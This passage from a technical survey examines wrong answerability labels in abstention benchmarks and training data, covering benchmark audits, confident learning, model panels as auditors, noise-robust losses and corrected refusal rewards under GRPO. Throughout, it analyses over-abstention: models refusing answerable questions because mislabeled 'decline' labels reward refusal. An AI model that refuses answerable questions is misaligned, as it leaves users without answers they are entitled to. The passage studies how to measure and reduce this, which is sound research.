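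Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, applied a stricter standard in trying to build "platinum benchmarks", tests so clean that every wrong answer is the model's fault. They drew 250 questions from SQuAD 2.0, gave them to leading models of the time, and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 86 questions as badly written and found wrong reference answers for 4 of the remaining 164. In all, 90 of the 250 questions (36%) had a fault. The average model made 56.2 apparent errors on the original questions and 9.9 on the cleaned set.

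The 36% is the share of questions judged bad, not the share with wrong answerability labels. One bad question was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowd worker had made by changing "is" to "isn't". The question is nonsense, but "decline" is still the right label because it has no answer. Other bad questions had too many acceptable answers to list. Rajpurkar and colleagues asked whether the label was right, while Vendrow and colleagues asked whether the question was clear enough to be a fair test.

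The paper's counts do not separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In an online thread, *Grammatical error in squad task 5ad2b72fd7d075001a42a022*, started by the user masharpe, a maintainer of the cleaned dataset recalled removing "a ton" of the unanswerable questions, "I think a majority". If half of the 250 questions were unanswerable, removing a majority of them would account for at least 63 of the 86 removals. This is possible, but it relies on the maintainer's memory.

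The thread concerned a question that had not been removed: "When did Francia discover that the Rhine entered had entered their borders?" The maintainer took it literally, so the right response is to decline, because the passage does not give a date for any such discovery. But masharpe wondered whether the writer meant to ask when the Rhine was first within Francia's borders. If so, the label would depend on whether the passage gives that date.

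Larger benchmarks can inherit such problems. For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues shortlisted 82 existing datasets, reviewed each one, and kept 17, including SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, so most of the labels come from the original datasets. They built three more datasets from GSM8K, MMLU's mathematics questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by copying each suitable problem and deleting everything before the final question. This removes much more than a single premise, so few of the shortened problems should still be answerable.

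However, the full versions keep their "answer" labels even if they were faulty to begin with. When Vendrow and colleagues reviewed 300 GSM8K problems, they found 26 badly written ones and one wrong answer. In one problem, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a buyer then divides 40 new cows among "the twenty stalls". If all 26 problems lacked a definite answer, β would be about 8% in a test with equal numbers of full and shortened problems.

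AbstentionBench also uses a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether each response is a refusal. The judge was right on 88% of a hand-labeled sample. This figure does not measure the accuracy of the answerability labels, because detecting a refusal doesn't require determining whether the question was answerable. The judge's errors distort the scores separately from any label errors. If it misclassifies 12% of refusals and 12% of other responses, a model that declines 5% of answerable questions will appear to decline about 16%.

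### How errors in a test change its scores

Let R be a model's true abstention recall and O its true over-abstention. If a share e of the test's "decline" labels is wrong, then

measured recall = (1 − e)R + eO

The second term rewards the model for declining questions it should have answered. This can put an overcautious model ahead of a much better one:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True recall | 0.95 | 0.90 |
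| True over-abstention | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Measured recall, e = 7% | 0.885 | 0.872 |
| Measured recall, e = 13% | 0.829 | 0.848 |

Model B refuses half of all answerable questions, yet it has the higher measured recall once e exceeds 9.4%. The formula assumes that a model declines mislabeled answerable questions at the same rate as other answerable questions. But mislabeled questions often look unanswerable, so even a good model may decline them more often.

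Reporting over-abstention as well would expose Model B, but wrong "answer" labels distort that measure too. If a share f of them is wrong, measured over-abstention is (1 − f)O + fR. With f at 5%, Model A appears to decline 6.7% of answerable questions instead of 2%. An auditor who knows both e and f can recover the true recall from the measured values R′ and O′:

R = ((1 − f)R′ − eO′) / (1 − e − f)

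The correction fails when a model has learned the test's labeling errors, which can happen if the same pipeline produced the training and test sets. Suppose a third model also has a true recall of 0.95 but has learned to decline the kind of answerable question that the pipeline mislabels. If it declines 90% of the mislabeled questions in the test, its measured recall at e = 13% is 0.944, compared with 0.829 for Model A.

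Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found a similar effect in image recognition. On the mislabeled test images, larger models matched the original, wrong labels more often than smaller models did, but matched the corrected labels less often. Correcting the labels did not change the overall rankings on the two datasets they examined. On ImageNet, though, 6% more mislabeled images would have put ResNet-18 ahead of the larger ResNet-50.

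Rankings can also stay the same despite errors in the answer key when tests allow abstention. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) studied models that answer questions about images. Their score works like a ternary reward with a penalty of c for a wrong answer. At c = 100, one mistake in the answer key can cancel the credit for a hundred correct answers, so they checked by hand the answers marked completely wrong and found that about 93% were in fact wrong.

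Whitehead and colleagues compared three methods of deciding when to abstain on each of four models. Some penalties were undeserved because the answer key was wrong, but removing them never changed the ranking of the methods. The methods had mostly lost points on the same questions. The best method had the largest share of undeserved penalties on every model, so its lead grew slightly after the correction. The researchers did not check the answers that the key had accepted.

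In other cases, the ranking changes a lot. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after researchers revised a benchmark. Errors distort a ranking least when they affect every model's score about equally. Wrong "decline" labels affect scores unequally because they favor models that refuse more.

### Finding individual errors with confident learning

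Confident learning, the method Northcutt and colleagues used, looks for labels that a classifier trained on the rest of the data would not predict. Applied to answerability labels, it works like this:

1. Divide the dataset into parts. Train a classifier on all but one part and apply it to the part left out, then repeat until every question has a predicted probability from a classifier that never saw its label.
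2. Average the probability of "decline" over the questions labeled "decline", and the probability of "answer" over those labeled "answer". These two averages serve as thresholds.
3. Count a question as truly unanswerable if its probability of "decline" reaches the first threshold, and as truly answerable if its probability of "answer" reaches the second. If it reaches both, use the more probable label. If it reaches neither, leave it out of the count.
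4. Scale the counts up to cover all the questions with each label. This gives an estimated number of errors.
5. Subtract the probability of the other label from that of the given label, and flag that number of questions with the lowest results.

Suppose 100 questions are labeled "decline" and 900 are labeled "answer". Of the "decline" questions, the method counts 60 as truly unanswerable, 15 as truly answerable and 25 as neither. The estimated error rate for this label is 15/75, or 20%, which means 20 wrong labels among the 100. Of the "answer" questions, it counts 792 as truly answerable, 8 as truly unanswerable and 100 as neither. The estimated error rate here is 8/800, or 1%, which means 9 wrong labels among the 900. The method then flags the 29 questions with the most suspicious labels. It also estimates that 20/911, or 2.2%, of truly answerable questions are labeled "decline" (α) and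 that 9/89, or 10%, of truly unanswerable questions are labeled "answer" (β).

Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. They showed each flagged example to five crowd workers and counted its label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, with a range from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for audio clips. At least 3.3% of all labels were wrong on average, so checking flagged labels finds errors roughly 15 times as fast as checking random ones.

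Many of these "errors" were disagreements. In a set of film reviews, the workers rejected 725 labels, but a majority supported the opposite label for only 173 of them. Unstated assumptions would probably cause many similar disagreements about answerability labels.

The 3.3% is a minimum because nobody checked the labels that the method did not flag. Checking a random sample of those labels would give an estimate of the errors the method missed. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 "decline" labels and the method flags 500, of which experts find 255 wrong. Counting only those errors gives a rate of 5.1%. If the experts then check 200 of the other 4,500 labels at random and find 10 wrong, about 225 of the 4,500 are likely to be wrong. The estimated error rate for the dataset rises to 9.6%, with an interval of roughly 7% to 12%.

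Confident learning assumes class-conditional noise, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. It can go badly wrong when errors also depend on the kind of question. Suppose a grader's faulty matching gives 60% of answerable questions with fractional answers a "decline" label. A classifier that recognizes these questions learns to give each of them a 0.6 probability of "decline". Confident learning is then likely to flag the correct "answer" labels instead of the wrong "decline" labels. A developer who changed the flagged labels without checking them would make the dataset worse.

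Checking also shows whether to correct a question or delete it. CRaFT's filter only discards questions and doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Correction may be more effective. In experiments by Luo, Wang and colleagues, rewriting training responses changed abstention much more than deleting them did.

### Panels of language models

A panel of language models can find suspicious labels without a specially trained classifier. Each model answers every question, and people inspect the questions on which any model disagrees with the label. Vendrow and colleagues used this method for their platinum benchmarks. On 100 mathematics questions from MMLU, they compared their corrections with an earlier set that experts had made by hand. The two sets agreed on 99 questions. On the other, the expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

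Statistics on many models' answers can narrow the search further. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a method that flags questions with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers, then has a language model review them before a person does. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the top-ranked questions were flawed.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Outside experts judged each question and its answer. Several models then tried each question repeatedly, and in-house experts made the final decision using both kinds of evidence. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and sent 1,143 to a second stage, where two expert teams separately proposed repairs.

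The remaining 689 questions stayed unresolved, often because the experts disagreed or lacked the necessary specialist knowledge. The true share of flawed questions could therefore be from 46%, if all the unresolved ones are sound, to 73%, if none are. An answerability audit on hard questions should report a range like this, because counting unresolved questions as correct would give an error rate that is too low.

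A panel of models misses a wrong label when every model agrees with it, as Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge. This is likely to happen with answerability labels. If an answerable problem labeled "decline" is too hard for every model on the panel, all of them may call it unanswerable.

Models often seem to miss the same flaws. When Shen and colleagues used a vote of five models, the share of flawed questions among those accepted fell from 13% to just under 8%. It would have fallen below 0.1% if five equally good models had missed flaws independently.

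### A test of a model as auditor

In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) measured how well a language model could clean a set of labels to which they had added errors. Each label marked a code change at Meta as "pass" if the company had merged it or "fail" if its authors or reviewers had abandoned it. The researchers flipped 25% of 185 labels at random. They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 each change with its label and told it to explain the label, or to set the label aside if the code didn't explain it.

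| True outcome | Label shown | Number | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | fail | 73 | 57 |
| Merged | fail (wrong) | 24 | 11 |
| Merged | pass | 66 | about 60 |
| Abandoned | pass (wrong) | 22 | 19 |

The audit cut the overall share of wrong labels from 24.9% to 20.4%, but almost all of the improvement was among the "fail" labels, where the share fell from 25% to 16%. Among the "pass" labels, it stayed at about 24%. Many abandoned changes look fine in the code, which would explain the wrong "pass" labels. Shahidi and colleagues also wrote the instructions to protect good changes, so different instructions might have changed the balance between wrong "pass" and wrong "fail" labels.

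An audit this one-sided could make a model's abstention worse. Suppose the same thing happened to answerability labels, with "fail" standing for "decline". The audit would lower α from 27% to 15% and raise β from 23% to 25%. With an intended threshold of 0.5, the earlier formula gives an effective threshold of 0.47 before the audit and 0.58 after it. The dataset would have fewer errors, but the model's threshold would be further from the intended one.

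A second test shows that a drop in noise can also be misleading. For 127 programming tasks, only hidden tests revealed which solutions had failed. The auditor cut the noise from 25.2% to 14.0% by setting aside 19 of the 21 wrong "fail" labels and 20 of the 27 correct ones. Dropping every "fail" label would have reduced the noise equally well.

### Why shared blind spots hide errors

An audit can miss many errors if the auditor has the same weaknesses as the system that produced the labels. In SUM, for example, the answerable problems still labeled "decline" are ones o3-mini failed to solve. If o3-mini audited its own edits, it would probably fail on most of these problems again and approve the labels.

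If an auditor detects a share d of the wrong labels and wrongly rejects a share w of the correct ones, the error rate it reports is

ed + (1 − e)w

Suppose 13% of the labels are wrong and the auditor never rejects a correct one. An auditor that detects 80% of the errors reports 10.4%. One that shares the generator's weaknesses and detects only 30% reports 3.9%, which makes the dataset look much cleaner than it is. (With d at 80% and w at 5%, the reported rate is 14.8%, close to the truth, but almost 30% of the rejected labels are correct.)

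A developer can estimate d by planting known errors and seeing how many the auditor finds. But random flips, like those in the test by Shahidi and colleagues, may be easier to detect than natural errors. If an auditor finds 80% of the planted errors but only 30% of the natural ones, the developer would raise the estimated error rate from 3.9% to 4.9%, still far below the true rate of 13%. Adding a second, similar model does not solve the problem either. If both models miss the same half of the errors, the overlap method estimates only the number in the other half.

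People can miss the same failures when they work from the same information. Shahidi and colleagues asked two teams of engineers to judge 56 of the programming tasks from a short description and the code, without the hidden tests. Of the 25 failed solutions that the model had set aside, one team recognized 2 and the other 3. Each team recognized 1 of the 11 other failures.

A better auditor therefore needs information or methods that the generator did not have. For an edited mathematics problem, this could be a solver or a short search program. In the blackboard problem with an average of 5 7/9, a program that tries every possible run of numbers would find the single answer and expose the wrong "decline" label, even if every language model on a panel had failed to solve it.

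## Losses and rewards that allow for wrong labels

An audit can show how many labels are wrong without finding them all. A developer who must train on the remaining errors can adjust the loss or reward to allow for them. Some adjustments give implausible labels less influence, and others use the estimated error rates to cancel the errors' effect on average.

### How hard each loss pulls on a wrong label

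Let p be the probability that the model gives to the response its label calls for. For a "decline" label, p is the probability of refusing. Cross-entropy, −log p, has a slope of −1/p, so an example gets more weight in training when the model gives its labeled response a lower probability. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, point out that this weighting is useful with clean data, because training concentrates on what the model has not yet learned, but that with noisy data training also concentrates on the wrong labels.

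Mean absolute error, which is proportional to 1 − p, has the same slope everywhere. Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise, generalized cross-entropy:

L = (1 − p^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1

Its slope is −p^(q−1). It approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0, and it equals mean absolute error when q is 1.

Suppose a model gives refusal a probability of 0.05 on the mislabeled clock question and gives the labeled response a probability of 0.9 on another question. The table shows the size of each slope and the pull on the model's internal score for the response. With two options, the pull is the slope multiplied by p(1 − p).

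| Loss | Slope at p = 0.05 | Slope at p = 0.9 | Pull on score at p = 0.05 | Pull on score at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 2.46 | 1.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

With cross-entropy, the gradient from the implausible label is almost ten times as large as the gradient from the plausible one, whereas with mean absolute error it is about half as large.

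A loss that pulls the model less strongly toward the labels also slows learning. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, Zhang and Sabuncu's network reached 39.9% accuracy after seven passes through the data with cross-entropy, but at most 38.3% in 2,000 passes with mean absolute error.

This drawback could be especially serious for abstention. A model that has never refused assigns a low probability to every "decline" label, including the correct ones. If it starts with a 1% chance of refusing, the gradient from these labels is about 25 times smaller with generalized cross-entropy than with cross-entropy, and about 100 times smaller with mean absolute error. Zhang and Sabuncu also describe a truncated version that ignores any label with a probability below a cutoff, such as 0.5. This version would ignore every "decline" label unless the model had already learned to refuse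 in some other way.

*Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) attributes the slow learning partly to the loss not being convex in the model's scores. The paper introduces a convex version and reports strong accuracy and faster training, especially with noisy labels.

### What the symmetry theorem guarantees

A loss is symmetric if its values for all labels add up to a constant. Mean absolute error is symmetric, since (1 − p) + p = 1 when there are two labels. Zhang and Sabuncu cite a theorem by Ghosh and colleagues that if labels flip uniformly at a rate below (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of classes, the model with the lowest symmetric loss on clean labels also has the lowest loss on the noisy ones. With two classes, "answer" and "decline", the limit is one half.

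When α and β differ, the guarantee holds only if the best model has zero loss on clean data. This means it must be possible to tell with certainty whether each question has an answer.

A short calculation shows what happens when some questions are uncertain. Let d be the share of similar questions marked "decline", so that d = α + (1 − α − β)u, and let P be the model's probability of refusing. The average of mean absolute error is

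d(1 − P) + (1 − d)P = d + (1 − 2d)P

This is lowest at P = 0 if d is below one half and at P = 1 if d is above it. The model therefore learns to follow the majority label.

With α at 0.2 and β at zero, a clearly answerable question has a d of 0.2, so a model trained with mean absolute error never refuses it, even under plain sampling. The model always refuses a question with a 40% chance of being unanswerable, because that question has a d of 0.52. Mean absolute error prevents stray refusals of clearly answerable questions but leaves the effective threshold at 0.375, the same as with cross-entropy.

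Generalized cross-entropy has a similar effect. With q at 0.7, the model refuses the clear question 1% of the time and the uncertain one 57% of the time, like a model trained with cross-entropy and sampled at a temperature of 0.3. Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise*, prove that using generalized cross-entropy is equivalent to correcting for a particular pattern of noise. That pattern treats all classes alike, so the correction cannot undo errors that mostly change "answer" labels to "decline".

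### A test on labels written by language models

Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, compared such losses on a task with realistic errors, marking the names of people, places and other entities in a text. They trained a small classifier, DistilBERT, on texts labeled by large language models. They also tested rules that mask suspicious labels so that training ignores them. A rule masks a label when the classifier disagrees with it and the classifier's confidence is below a threshold fitted during training.

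These are the average F1 scores on correctly labeled test data:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy | Masking only suspected missing names | Best masking rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 69.6 | 69.3 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| NoiseBench | 73.7 | 73.3 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
| OntoNotes | 58.7 | 58.7 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Wikigold | 62.2 | 62.5 | 63.1 | 63.5 |

Generalized cross-entropy made almost no difference. The best masking rule gained 0.8 to 2.0 points, but it was chosen from six by test score on each dataset. The rule for missing names, which the researchers recommend as a default, gained about one point on three datasets and lost slightly on the fourth. A single rule for all kinds of error lowered the score to 64.4 on BC5CDR and 56.9 on OntoNotes. When the researchers used the true labels to mask every error in NoiseBench, the classifier performed nearly as well as it did with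 clean training data, so most of the possible gain depends on finding the errors.

A missing name resembles a false-unanswerable label because the labeler overlooked something in both cases. The results suggest that if most errors in a dataset are of this kind, a developer should mask only doubtful "decline" labels. But Merdjanovska and colleagues did not test models that generate text, and this rule could also mask correct "decline" labels if the model has not yet learned to refuse.

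### Correcting the loss with known error rates

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe two corrections that use the error rates directly. For answerability, the rates form the matrix

T = [ 1 − α, α ; β, 1 − β ]

This is the earlier two-by-two table of label errors, with a row for each true class.

#### Forward correction

Forward correction adds the expected label errors to the model's prediction before comparing it with the label. If the model refuses with probability P, the predicted chance of a "decline" label is α + (1 − α − β)P. The loss is

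−log(α + (1 − α − β)P) for a "decline" label

−log(1 − α − (1 − α − β)P) for an "answer" label

The average loss is lowest when the predicted chance of a "decline" label equals its actual frequency:

α + (1 − α − β)P = α + (1 − α − β)u

This gives P = u, so the model learns the true probability that the question is unanswerable, and abstaining when P exceeds t again means abstaining when u exceeds t. In the earlier example, 52% of similar questions are marked "decline", so the model learns (0.52 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.4 and answers when t is 0.5.

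If β is zero, fine-tuning would keep the ordinary loss for answers and use −log(α + (1 − α)P) for refusals, where P is the probability of the whole refusal text. With α at 0.2, the slope at P = 0.05 falls from 20 to 3.3. This weakens the effect of "decline" labels but not of "answer" labels, which suits data where only "decline" labels are wrong. But a model that almost never refuses would again learn very slowly, so a developer might have to start with ordinary cross-entropy.

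#### Backward correction

Backward correction multiplies the losses for the two labels by the inverse of T. When β is zero, a "decline" label keeps its ordinary loss, and an "answer" label gets

(ℓ(answer) − α · ℓ(decline)) / (1 − α)

where ℓ(answer) and ℓ(decline) are the ordinary losses for the two labels. With α at 0.2, this is 1.25 · ℓ(answer) − 0.25 · ℓ(decline). An answerable question has an "answer" label 80% of the time and a "decline" label 20% of the time, so its average loss is

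0.8 · (1.25 · ℓ(answer) − 0.25 · ℓ(decline)) + 0.2 · ℓ(decline) = ℓ(answer)

Patrini and colleagues prove that, with backward correction, the average loss on noisy labels equals the average loss on clean labels for every model. Forward correction guarantees only that the same model minimizes both.

Backward correction can be unstable in practice. The term −0.25 · ℓ(decline) has no lower limit, so a model can keep reducing its loss by pushing the probability of refusal towards zero on questions marked "answer". The correction also divides by 1 − α − β, which greatly magnifies the loss when the two rates sum to nearly 1. Forward correction did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments on images and film reviews.

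#### Why correct rates do not prevent memorization

Both corrections rely on averages over many similar questions, but a large model can memorize individual labels. Toner and Storkey give an example with two clearly distinct classes and 40% of labels flipped. Without memorizing labels, a model can't get below an average loss of 0.673 under either ordinary cross-entropy or forward correction. By memorizing them, it can reach 0 with ordinary cross-entropy and 0.511 with forward correction, even when the correction uses the true flip rates.

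When errors go only one way, a model can lower its loss even more by memorizing wrong labels. Suppose 90% of questions are answerable and the model can always recognize them. Suppose also that 20% of the answerable questions are wrongly labeled "decline" (α = 0.2) and no unanswerable questions are wrongly labeled "answer" (β = 0). Under forward correction, a model that behaves correctly has an average loss of 0.45, while one that has memorized every wrong "decline" label has a loss of 0.16.

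Toner and Storkey estimate the loss that a good model should have and keep the training loss from falling below it. If the loss on a batch falls below that value, the update reverses direction until the loss rises again. They report that this makes models much more robust with almost no extra computation.

### A loss that lets the model skip a label

Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, gave an image classifier an extra output for examples whose labels it cannot make sense of. They call this abstaining, but it means abstaining from learning a label, which is different from declining a user's question. "Skipping" is a clearer name here. Their loss is

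L = (1 − s) · (−log(p / (1 − s))) + κ · log(1 / (1 − s))

where s is the probability of skipping, p is the probability of the labeled class, and κ is the penalty for skipping. (They write the penalty as α, which has nothing to do with the error rate α.)

Training makes skipping more likely when κ is less than (1 − s) · (−log(p / (1 − s))). When s is 0.1 and the labeled class has 5% of the remaining probability, this expression is about 2.7, so training with κ = 1 makes skipping more likely. If the labeled class has 90% instead, the expression is about 0.1 and training makes skipping less likely.

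In one experiment, Thulasidasan and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the training images and added a smudge to each. With ordinary training, these changes cut accuracy from over 82% to under 75%. With the extra output, the classifier learned to skip the smudged images and almost no others. Removing the skipped images and training an ordinary classifier on the rest raised accuracy. With longer training, however, the classifier with the extra output started to memorize the random labels.

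An answerability model of this kind would have three outputs: answer, decline and skip. It might learn, for example, that labels on questions with fractional answers are unreliable. The developer would have to remove the skip output before deployment or use it only to choose which labels to check. If the model instead treated "skip" as a refusal, unreliable labels would cause over-abstention.

The method is best at finding labels that are hard to predict, which are not always the wrong ones. If a faulty grader gave the label "decline" to 95% of questions with fractional answers, that label would be easy to predict and the model would be unlikely to skip it. The model might also skip correct labels on borderline questions.

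### A corrected reward for refusing

Backward correction also works for rewards such as those of Shi and colleagues, where a correct answer or a refusal earns 1 if it matches the label. When β is zero, the correction doesn't change the rewards on questions marked "decline", but it penalizes a refusal by α/(1 − α) on questions marked "answer".

The average reward for refusing an answerable question is then

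α · 1 − (1 − α) · α/(1 − α) = 0

Without the penalty for refusing, the average reward for a refusal is α, so refusing is worthwhile on questions the model rarely gets right. For SUM's half-edited mixture, where α is at most 11.6%, the penalty is 0.13.

The full correction also raises the reward for a correct answer to 1/(1 − α), to make up for the times when a wrong label denies the reward. These are the values for α = 0.2:

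| Response to an answerable question | Label "answer" (80%) | Label "decline" (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | −0.25 | 1 | 0 |

The higher reward for correct answers matters when the model is unsure whether a question has an answer. Suppose a question has a 45% chance of being unanswerable, and the model would always answer it correctly if it had an answer. Attempting it should earn 0.55 on average and refusing 0.45. With the charge but not the higher reward, attempting earns only 0.44, so the model would learn to refuse.

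#### Why group normalization interferes

GRPO can undo this balance, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. Suppose a group of eight responses contains one refusal and seven wrong answers. Under a "decline" label, the refusal's advantage is +2.65. Under an "answer" label, it is −2.65, whether the charge is 0.25 or 0.001. With α at 0.2, the average is

0.2 · 2.65 − 0.8 · 2.65 = −1.59

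The correction now strongly discourages refusing hard questions, which encourages guessing when the model is unsure whether a question has an answer. Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, avoids this. With it, the refusal's advantage is +0.875 under a "decline" label and −0.219 under an "answer" label, and the average is zero.

#### Why false-answerable labels are harder to correct

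When β is above zero, the corrected reward for a refusal is (1 − α)/(1 − α − β) under a "decline" label and −α/(1 − α − β) under an "answer" label. The full correction also subtracts β/(1 − α − β) from the reward for a correct attempt on a question marked "decline". This subtraction can't be applied, because such questions have no answer key for checking attempts.

Leaving out this subtraction does limited harm on clear questions. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.2, attempting an unanswerable question would earn at most 0.23 on average, even if the attempt always matched the faulty key, while refusing would earn 1. The omission matters more on questions whose answerability is unclear to the model, because there it favours guessing over refusing.

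### Noise-corrected GRPO

Experiments on corrected rewards have dealt with errors in grading answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai et al., 2025) introduced forward and backward corrections for policy-gradient training. According to Zhu and Kang, these methods assume random, independent errors and require known error rates.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* makes similar assumptions. Each response is either right or wrong, the grader errs at random with rates ρ+ and ρ−, and the two rates add up to less than 1. The corrected reward is

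r̂ = (r − ρ+) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)

where r is the grader's verdict, 1 or 0. With ρ+ at 0.1 and ρ− at 0.2, an accepted response earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. Correct responses then earn 1 on average, and wrong ones earn 0.

Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction because it subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any shift or positive rescaling. The researchers therefore either used Dr. GRPO or divided by an estimate of what the rewards' standard deviation would have been without grading errors.

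In their first experiments, they flipped rewards at known rates and trained with Dr. GRPO. The correction helped in all 16 comparisons, which covered five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. These are some of the results, as accuracy in percent:

| Model and test | ρ+, ρ− | No noise | Noise, no correction | Noise, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
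| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

These gains may come partly from giving the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group's mean removes the shift, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/(1 − ρ+ − ρ−). The extra weight might also explain how the corrected Llama model beat training without noise, which removing a bias could not do by itself. The researchers suggest that the correction acts as regularization.

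They then used existing reward models as graders and estimated the error rates. For Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, the correction raised accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2% with one grader and from 64.0% to 68.5% with another. On programming problems, the gains were only 0.1 and 1.5 points.

The results with ordinary GRPO are less certain. For Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, accuracy was 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with rescaled rewards alone, and 79.1% with both rescaled rewards and the adjusted standard deviation. The researchers conclude that rescaling alone is harmful. But by their own algebra, rescaling alone gives the same advantages as no correction, so the 3.7-point gap between them probably reflects variation between runs. The full method's gain of 2.6 points over no correction is smaller than that gap, so it may also reflect such variation.

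### When the errors depend on the question

Zhu and Kang tested Cai and colleagues' forward correction on wrong answer keys instead of random flips. Half of the mathematics problems had a wrong key, and they gave the method the true error rates. Neither this method nor four other modified algorithms consistently beat plain GRPO, and all five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on correct keys.

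The correction also failed on the natural errors in BIRD, the dataset of database queries. Models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on the repaired examples. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, did significantly worse with the correction than with plain GRPO on the same faulty data.

A correction based on average error rates can fail when a question has a wrong answer key, because the grader rejects the right answer to that question every time. The right answer then gets a negative advantage whenever another response matches the key, and multiplying all advantages by the same positive number leaves that advantage negative. Zhu and Kang did not test noise-corrected GRPO, but its version for Dr. GRPO has this limitation.

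A corrected reward for refusing could do better, because all wrong "decline" labels reward the same response. Penalties for refusing similar questions with correct labels can offset the reward that a refusal wrongly earns on a mislabeled one. This works only if the model treats those questions alike. If it memorizes individual questions, it can still earn the reward on each mislabeled one.

The penalty also has to match the error rate for each kind of question. Suppose 60% of answerable questions with fractional answers are marked "decline", but the average error rate α is only 3%. With a penalty of 0.03, refusing one of these questions still earns 0.59 on average, while answering it correctly earns 0.41, so the model would do best to refuse them all.

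#### Replacing doubtful keys during training

Yang and colleagues, who distinguished active from inactive wrong keys, tried replacing suspicious keys instead of correcting for an error rate. Their method, online label refinement, tracks the model's most frequent answer to each problem. It replaces the key with that answer if the answer has become more common during training and has also been the most frequent one over the whole run so far. They compared it with older methods for noisy labels, using Qwen3-4B-Base and wrong keys on half of the problems. The figures are averages on six mathematics benchmarks:

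| Method | Active wrong keys | Inactive wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| Penalty for overconfidence | 36.6% | 38.1% |
| Label smoothing | 35.1% | 37.9% |
| Keeping only examples with a small loss | 18.1% | 36.6% |
| Online label refinement | 41.9% | 44.9% |

Keeping examples with a small loss is a standard way to find clean labels in supervised training. It fails in GRPO because a small loss often means all the responses in a group earned the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the example. With online label refinement, more than 90% of the majority answers on the selected problems were correct.

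This method could restore the answer 22.5° to the clock question if it were applied to answerability labels. But models can also repeatedly give the same invented answer to an unanswerable question, as o3-mini did when it assumed that a dish costs the same at every restaurant. The method might then replace a correct "decline" label with that answer, so it could lower α but raise β.

### Estimating the error rates

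Every correction based on error rates needs estimates of those rates, and the most direct way to get them is to audit a random sample of labels. To estimate a grader's error rates, the noise-corrected GRPO paper set aside 20% of the GSM8K training set, about 1,494 problems, changed numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and counted the reward model's mistakes. By the paper's own bound, this estimates 1 − ρ+ − ρ− to within about 0.11. But a model's real mistakes may be harder to recognize than altered numbers, so the estimate of ρ+ could be too low.

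Patrini and colleagues estimate the rates from the noisy labels alone, using "perfect examples" that certainly belong to one class. If a question is certainly answerable, any "decline" label on it is an error, so the chance of a "decline" label is exactly α. The developer trains an ordinary classifier on the noisy labels and looks at its most extreme predictions. If its predicted chance of "decline" ranges from 6% to 95%, the estimates are 6% for α and 5% for β.

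One badly estimated probability can spoil this result, as de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, point out. They use a group of confidently classified examples instead of a single one:

1. Split the data in two, and train a classifier on the first part to score each example.
2. In the second part, select the examples that most clearly belong to one class, with a minimum number so that the group isn't too small.
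3. Count how often each label occurs in the group.

If the group contains 500 clearly answerable questions and 30 of them are marked "decline", the estimate of α is 6%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. A larger group would reduce the sampling error but would probably include more questions from the wrong class.

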